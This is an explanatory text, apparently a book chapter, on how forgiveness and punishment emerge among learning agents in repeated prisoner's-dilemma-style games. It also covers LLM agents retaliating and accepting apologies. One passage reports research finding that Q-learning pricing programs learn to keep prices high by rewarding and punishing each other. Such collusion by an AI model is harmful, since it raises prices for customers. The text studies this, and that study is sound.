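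Game theorists who model apology usually assume that it lowers the offender's payoff. Suppose the offender can transfer points directly to the victim. A deliberate defection gains 2 points, so any transfer above 2 makes it unprofitable to defect and then apologise. A transfer of 3 also makes up the victim's whole loss. It leaves the offender 1 point worse off than if both had cooperated, so the pair loses 1 point in total. Under contrite tit-for-tat the pair loses 2, because the offender compensates the victim by accepting another one-sided defection. A direct transfer also avoids that second defection, which the players might misread in turn.

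Costly apologies don't solve the problem of disagreement, and they create a new way to cheat. Two players who alternate defections after a misreading each lose half a point a round, so an innocent player who expects the feud to last more than five rounds does better to hand over 2.5 points at once. A dishonest partner could exploit this by repeatedly pretending to be offended and collecting the points. An agent that apologizes this way therefore needs some check on the accusation, such as a shared record or an arbitrator, or at least a limit on how often it will apologize.

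## What agents learn about forgiving and punishing

The designer of a conditional cooperator can fix in advance when it forgives and how it punishes, or let the agent learn this by trying different responses to defection and keeping the ones that earn more. Selfish learners sometimes learn to forgive this way, but much depends on whom they learn with. Two beginners who learn only from each other usually end up defecting.

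### Two beginners

Lerer and Peysakhovich encountered this when they trained pairs of learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner had a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners were trained by policy gradient, a method that, after a batch of games, makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely.

Each player got 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe the other two payoffs inconsistently, but their results make sense if a player got 1 + w for defecting on a cooperator and −1.5w for cooperating with a defector. With w above zero this is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation did not reliably emerge. It did emerge at w = −0.5, when the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma because cooperating had the higher payoff against both a cooperator (1 rather than 0.5) and a defector (0.75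 rather than 0).

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that permanent defection is simpler than the strategies that maintain cooperation, and that learners can reach it from more starting points. In the donation game, for example, a player benefits from cooperating only if its partner's p − q exceeds c/b. A beginner that moves at random responds to cooperation and defection alike, so its p − q is zero. When both players start this way, both learn to defect, and soon neither sees enough cooperation to learn how to reward it.

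Tit-for-tat can nevertheless spread in evolutionary models, where it needs only a few partners of its own kind. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and games of 20 rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players get 60 points each, while a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector gets 19, one less than it would get by defecting. Tit-for-tat does better than defection once it makes up more than 1 in 37 of the population. Two learners have no such population, so if one happens to try reciprocity while the other is still defecting, it scores less than if it had defected too.

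### A population of selfish learners

Wolfe and Plotkin put 2,500 selfish learners together in a donation game where c/b is one half. Each learner starts at a random point (p, q) on the map of reactive strategies. At every step, it plays everyone in the population, then changes p and q in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest, without looking ahead. Its learning rate determines how far it moves. Wolfe and Plotkin keep every p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to an error rate of 0.1%.

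When the learners all had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, with q at about one half. With b = 1, two players using exactly that strategy each earn 0.499 a round, compared with 0.4995 for two unconditional cooperators and 0.0005 for two defectors.

Forgiveness collapses first in both populations. At the start, the average p − q is zero, so cooperating brings no advantage and every learner lowers both p and q. The later outcome depends on how much reciprocity remains after this decline.

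The fast learners become defectors within a few steps, which leaves the slow ones with partners who almost never cooperate. A slow learner's response to cooperation (p) then hardly affects its payoff, because the learner uses it in only one round in a thousand. Its response to defection (q) matters in all the other rounds, so against pure defectors q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps nearly all its reciprocity, and becomes something close to tit-for-tat.

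This can't happen if everyone learns at the same speed. All the learners' p and q fall together, so they lose reciprocity along with forgiveness. When the last of them reaches the minimum q, the equal-rate population has a higher average p than the varied one, but its most reciprocal members have a lower p, which matters more than the average.

By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, a few reciprocators can outweigh many defectors if the learner also reciprocates. Suppose nobody forgives any more and the learner's own p − q is 0.9. One partner whose p − q is also 0.9 then pulls the learner towards cooperation more strongly than 42 complete defectors pull it towards defection, because two reciprocal players return each other's cooperation for many rounds. If the learner is itself a defector, this exchange doesn't happen, and the same partner outweighs only one and a half defectors. The most reciprocal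 learners therefore start to recover first. In the simulation, some had become more forgiving before any of the defectors began to change.

Wolfe and Plotkin also swapped the learning rates as soon as all forgiveness had gone. The population that began with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when its agents then all learned at the same, sufficiently low rate, while the population that began with equal rates still ended in defection when its agents were given varied ones. So variation is useful only during the collapse, when it preserves reciprocity, and can't create reciprocity afterwards.

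The recovery also determines how forgiving the learners become. Once everyone fully returns cooperation, a learner surrounded by stricter partners gains by forgiving more, because this ends feuds and its partners reward its cooperation. If the others forgive too much, it gains by forgiving less. These incentives balance when q is 1 − c/b − 0.001, or 0.499, which is the safety ceiling for the game. The learners therefore find the right amount of forgiveness without anyone building it in, but they leave no margin below the ceiling.

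Because the margin was missing, several very forgiving learners began to lower their p and exploit the others as average forgiveness approached one half. The others became less forgiving in response, and all but one of the exploiters then returned to full reciprocity. The last one still had a p of 0.68 after 25,000 steps. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the run with a weighted sample of 125 learners and multiplied the learning rates by 100. After ten billion more steps, the exploiter had nearly returned to full reciprocity.

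### After a disturbance

A population at generous tit-for-tat is easily destabilized. If every learner becomes slightly more forgiving, everyone's p − q drops below c/b and defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal, moderate learning rates then never recovers. In a simulation with 250 learners, raising every q by one millionth made an equal-rate population fall to the minimum level of forgiveness, from which it can only end in defection. A population with varied rates also lost its forgiveness, but the slow learners again kept their reciprocity and the population recovered.

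They tested this more widely by shifting the strategies of a random share of the learners in random directions, by up to 0.01. They ran 500 populations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. Every learner returned to full reciprocity in all 500 varied populations, while none did in the equal-rate ones. The error rate stayed at 0.1%, so these runs don't test what would happen if the learners made more mistakes in their moves.

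The result also depends on a reasonably large population and a high enough b/c. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 populations for each combination of population size, benefit and variety of learning rates. Outcomes were mixed with ten learners, but with a thousand there was a sharp boundary between cooperation and its absence. More variety allowed cooperation at a lower b/c, though below some ratio no amount of variety was enough.

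Random noise in learning can have the same effect as slow learners. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update, a population with equal learning rates also settled near generous tit-for-tat. They cite a 2023 paper by Barfuss and Meylahn, which similarly found that random fluctuations in reinforcement learning increased cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But of 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, and the other 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich's pairs were in a similar situation, though they had a richer set of strategies and a different learning method.

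It is less clear how much of this applies to real agents. Each simulated learner uses the exact change in its average payoff against all 2,499 others, whereas a real agent would have to estimate this from a sample of games. The simulated learners also remember only their partner's last move, so they can't play win-stay, lose-shift or contrition, and the simulations can't show whether learners would prefer these strategies to random forgiveness.

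### Training against a fixed field

Another way to avoid the problem of two beginners is to train against opponents that already know how to play. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against a library of more than 170 others. Most of the training was evolutionary. They started with 40 candidate strategies, kept the ten that scored best, replaced the rest with altered copies and repeated this for 500 generations. For strategies based on tables of probabilities, they used a particle swarm, which repeatedly shifts each candidate's settings towards the best ones found so far. During a match, the strategies follow the rules selected in training and do not learn.

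Harper and colleagues then ran tournaments of 176 strategies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and repeated each tournament 50,000 times. In one version the players made no errors, and in the other each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. Three designs took part in both a version trained without noise and one trained at 5%. The table shows the two designs whose versions all finished in the top fifteen of both tournaments:

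| Design | Trained | Points a round, no errors | Points a round, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 5 hidden nodes | Without noise | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Neural network, 5 hidden nodes | With noise | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 16-state machine | Without noise | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| 16-state machine | With noise | 2.92 | 2.52 |

Training with noise lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.05 points in the tournament without errors and raised it by 0.12 to 0.14 in the noisy one. The two noise-trained strategies in the table came second and third in the noisy tournament. DBS, Au and Nau's hand-written program for telling accidental moves from intentional ones, won with 2.57 points. It came first in at least three quarters of the repetitions, although Harper and colleagues found that with its default settings it doesn't win at 1% noise.

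The successful trained strategies don't defect first, and they retaliate quickly against weak opponents. Harper and colleagues show this with the rate of cooperation in each round, which reveals how soon a strategy retaliates but doesn't isolate how it treats a single accident. The most direct evidence about forgiveness comes from a strategy that remembers only one round, trained without noise. Its probabilities of cooperating are:

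| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| It cooperated, the opponent defected | 0.52 |
| It defected, the opponent cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0.12 |

So it forgives about half of all betrayals but is reluctant to cooperate after mutual defection. The winners in Glynatsi and colleagues' tournaments behaved the same way. It never shows contrition, so if it defects by mistake on a partner that keeps cooperating, it goes on defecting.

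That makes it bad at recovering from mistakes when it plays a copy of itself. After one accidental defection, and assuming no further errors, two copies would take about 100 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, compared with three for two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3. Training never rewarded this kind of recovery, because the opponents were other programs and no player made errors. When Harper and colleagues allowed only deterministic responses to the last round, training produced Grim trigger.

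Memory probably helps the noise-trained strategies avoid this. The neural networks use the opponent's total number of defections as well as the last two rounds, and the state machines can retain information from earlier in the match. A table based mainly on the last two rounds did less well under noise, even when Harper and colleagues trained it at the 5% error rate. They suggest that two rounds are too few to distinguish accidents from probing defections, retaliation and apologies.

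The tournament included five versions of generous tit-for-tat, with q ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, and none finished in the top fifteen under noise. Spiteful tit-for-tat, which defects forever after two defections in a row, came ninth. Selective forgiveness therefore did better in this tournament than general forgiveness. The trained strategies also had an advantage because they met many of the same opponents in the tournament as in training. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the opponents.

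### Q-learners and price-setting programs

Some learners learn to cooperate while playing only against copies of themselves. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the total future reward for each move in each situation. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the table after each reward. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who share one such table and remember the last round.

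Under these conditions, learning can settle on only three strategies: always-defect, Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is excluded because it is not always the best reply to itself after a defection. Learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift if random moves are rare and the discount factor is above (T − R)/(R − P), which is also the threshold above which a single round of mutual defection deters cheating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 1, so no learner that discounts the future at all can settle on win-stay, lose-shift. In a donation game with a discount factor of 0.9, b must be more than about 2.1 times c.

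Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who start out defecting can reach win-stay, lose-shift if their first estimates are optimistic enough. Without random moves, it happens like this:

1. Both players defect, and the estimate for defecting falls as the low rewards come in.
2. It drops below the estimate for cooperating, which was set too high at the start. Since the players share a table, both switch to cooperation at the same moment.
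3. After a round of mutual cooperation the table still favours defecting, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
4. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls until continued cooperation looks better. From then on both cooperate.

The starting estimate for continued cooperation has to lie between the value of alternating and the value of cooperating forever. If it is lower, the players keep alternating.

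In the version without random moves, these players never learn to punish. They always act alike, so neither ever sees a one-sided defection. They would answer such a defection by defecting only because the table started out that way. A second theorem covers players who sometimes move at random. These moves act like execution errors and let the players experience defection and recovery during training. The theorem shows that cooperation can still emerge if the random moves are rare and the table changes slowly.

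Sharing a table also removes the hardest part of learning to cooperate, having one player go first. Two independent learners would rarely switch at the same moment, and the one that switched alone would be exploited. Bertrand and colleagues report that deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network, behave similarly in self-play. Because a designer can't set a network's first estimates directly, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training it with completely random moves. This should produce optimistic estimates, because a random partner cooperates half the time.

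Economists study the same behaviour in pricing software. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and a price cut is a defection. Bertrand and colleagues report that earlier work by Emilio Calvano and others found that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other. They distinguish this from high prices among learners with no memory, which can't retaliate and so must be cooperating for some other reason. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. Adopting it raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with the programs having learned to cooperate, but we can't tell from margins alone whether any program punished another.

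### A partner that teaches by punishing

An agent with fixed rules can also teach a learner to cooperate. In Coins, the selfish learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained from scratch learned to exploit a pure cooperator but to cooperate with amTFT. Against a fixed defector it also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the defector was already trained and reached the coins so fast that the learner got few rewards to learn from.

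The amTFT agent solves the problem that keeps two untrained agents from learning to cooperate. It already rewards cooperation and punishes defection when the learner begins training, so cooperating benefits the learner from the start. The learner doesn't have to understand the rule or know when a punishment will end. It only needs to learn that it scores lower in games where it takes the wrong coins. Even a purely selfish designer would do better with amTFT than with a defecting agent in this setting, because the learner learns to cooperate with amTFT.

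Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where punishment deters only a very patient learner and their training method was unstable with one. A rough calculation from the match scores shows why the learner must be so patient. Each player ends a match about 6 points worse off under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. If the match lasts 1,000 steps, that is 0.006 points a step. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Pong agents with a discount factor of 0.99, at which even endless mutual defection counts as a loss of only 0.006/(1 − 0.99) = 0.6 points. Scoring gives the learner 1 point immediately, and no punishment by mutual defection, however long, would outweigh that, because most of it would come too late to matter to the learner.

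In Coins, mutual defection lowers the score by about 66 points over 500 steps, or 0.13 a step. At the discount factor of 0.98 used in Coins, endless mutual defection amounts to a loss of 6.6 points, far more than the 1 point gained by taking a coin. In Pong, the threat of endless defection would deter the learner only if its discount factor were above about 0.994. A small change in the discount factor makes a large difference to how much the learner values later points. A point 100 steps away is worth 0.37 points now at 0.99, and 0.55 at 0.994.

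In opponent shaping, a learning agent influences another learner more actively, by predicting how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. Foerster and colleagues proposed an early version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), in which an agent includes its partner's next learning step in its own calculation. Wolfe and Plotkin cite the same work as evidence that learners without this foresight struggle to reach cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the agent must know how its partner learns, and that the partner must have enough time to learn. An amTFT agent can protect itself in a single game without either. But it punishes a beginner's clumsy first moves by the same rule as a trained cheat's deliberate defections, and never adjusts to what the beginner has learned.

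### Language-model agents

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation before they play their first round, and a designer can also give them written instructions. This makes it difficult to separate what a model has learned from what its instructions contain.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether such an agent would retaliate and then repair cooperation. They used Google's Gemini Pro in a game where two players each choose a quantity x and earn x times (15 minus the combined quantity). The pair earns the most in total when each player chooses 3.75, but either player could then earn more by choosing a larger quantity. Two selfish players would choose 5 each.

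The agents started at a quantity of 5. One cut to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. Yao and colleagues then took control of the second player. In round 6 they made it choose 5.625, its most profitable choice against a cooperator, and in round 7 they made it cut its quantity to 2.5 as an apology. The table also includes the profits, calculated from the rules of the game.

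| Situation | Agent's quantity | Other player's quantity | Profits (agent, other player) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1, 28.1 |
| Betrayal, if the agent did not respond | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1, 31.6 |
| Agent's retaliation | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9, 24.6 |
| Forced apology | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8, 21.9 |

The agent raised its quantity to 5 in response to the betrayal and returned to 3.75 in response to the apology. The exact timing is uncertain because the paper pairs each reply with the move that provoked it, although the players were supposed to choose simultaneously.

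The retaliation was mild. The agent's most profitable reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, so choosing 5 lowered its own payoff by about 0.1 points and the other player's by about 1.8. The other player gave up much more by apologising, ending with about 6 points less than under cooperation, while the agent got nearly 5 more. The test therefore shows that an agent accepted generous amends, but not whether it would have forgiven without them, or whether two language-model agents would have ended a feud by themselves, since the experimenters made the offender apologise.

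Yao and colleagues describe the episode as a loss and recovery of trust. They fit the agent's choices with two weights, one on the other player's profit and one on keeping the quantities equal. The quantities themselves are better evidence than the weights, for two reasons. At each step they have one equation for two weights, and they obtain the punishment weight after the betrayal by setting trust to zero. The values they give after the apology, full trust and no punishment, also do not satisfy their own equation if the quantities were 3.75 and 2.5.

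This is also a single demonstration. The paper doesn't say how many times the test was repeated, and one successful repair would not be very surprising even if the agent failed most of the time. Yao and colleagues say that other models with long context windows behave similarly, but they give no figures. The cooperative prompt printed for their other game, in which players bid for a share of a resource, tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it. If the agent in the quantity game had similar instructions, its retaliation may show only that it followed them.

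Cooperation in the same experiments was fragile in two other ways. The agents knew when the game would end, and one of them raised its quantity to 4.5 near the end and to 5.25 in the final round. In games with more than two players, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's choices but became erratic when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its profit from the total but can't tell who defected, so it cannot punish one player without also harming the others.

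*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses a design better suited to measuring forgiveness under noise. The researchers tell a language model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and have it write a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language. They convert the description into a program, which then plays every other program in matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each player's move has a 10% chance of being reversed, so about 190 rounds in each match contain at least one error, enough to measure how a strategy responds to accidents. Anyone can also read the program to see what it does after a defection.

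*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* describes what appears to be the same study.

This 2026 paper used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, and reports that the choice of model affected which attitudes succeeded, with GPT-4o favouring aggressive agents. It compares only overall success, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from how the programs handled accidental defections. It also tests the advice a model gives before a match, and the same model might respond quite differently if it chose each move itself after being betrayed.
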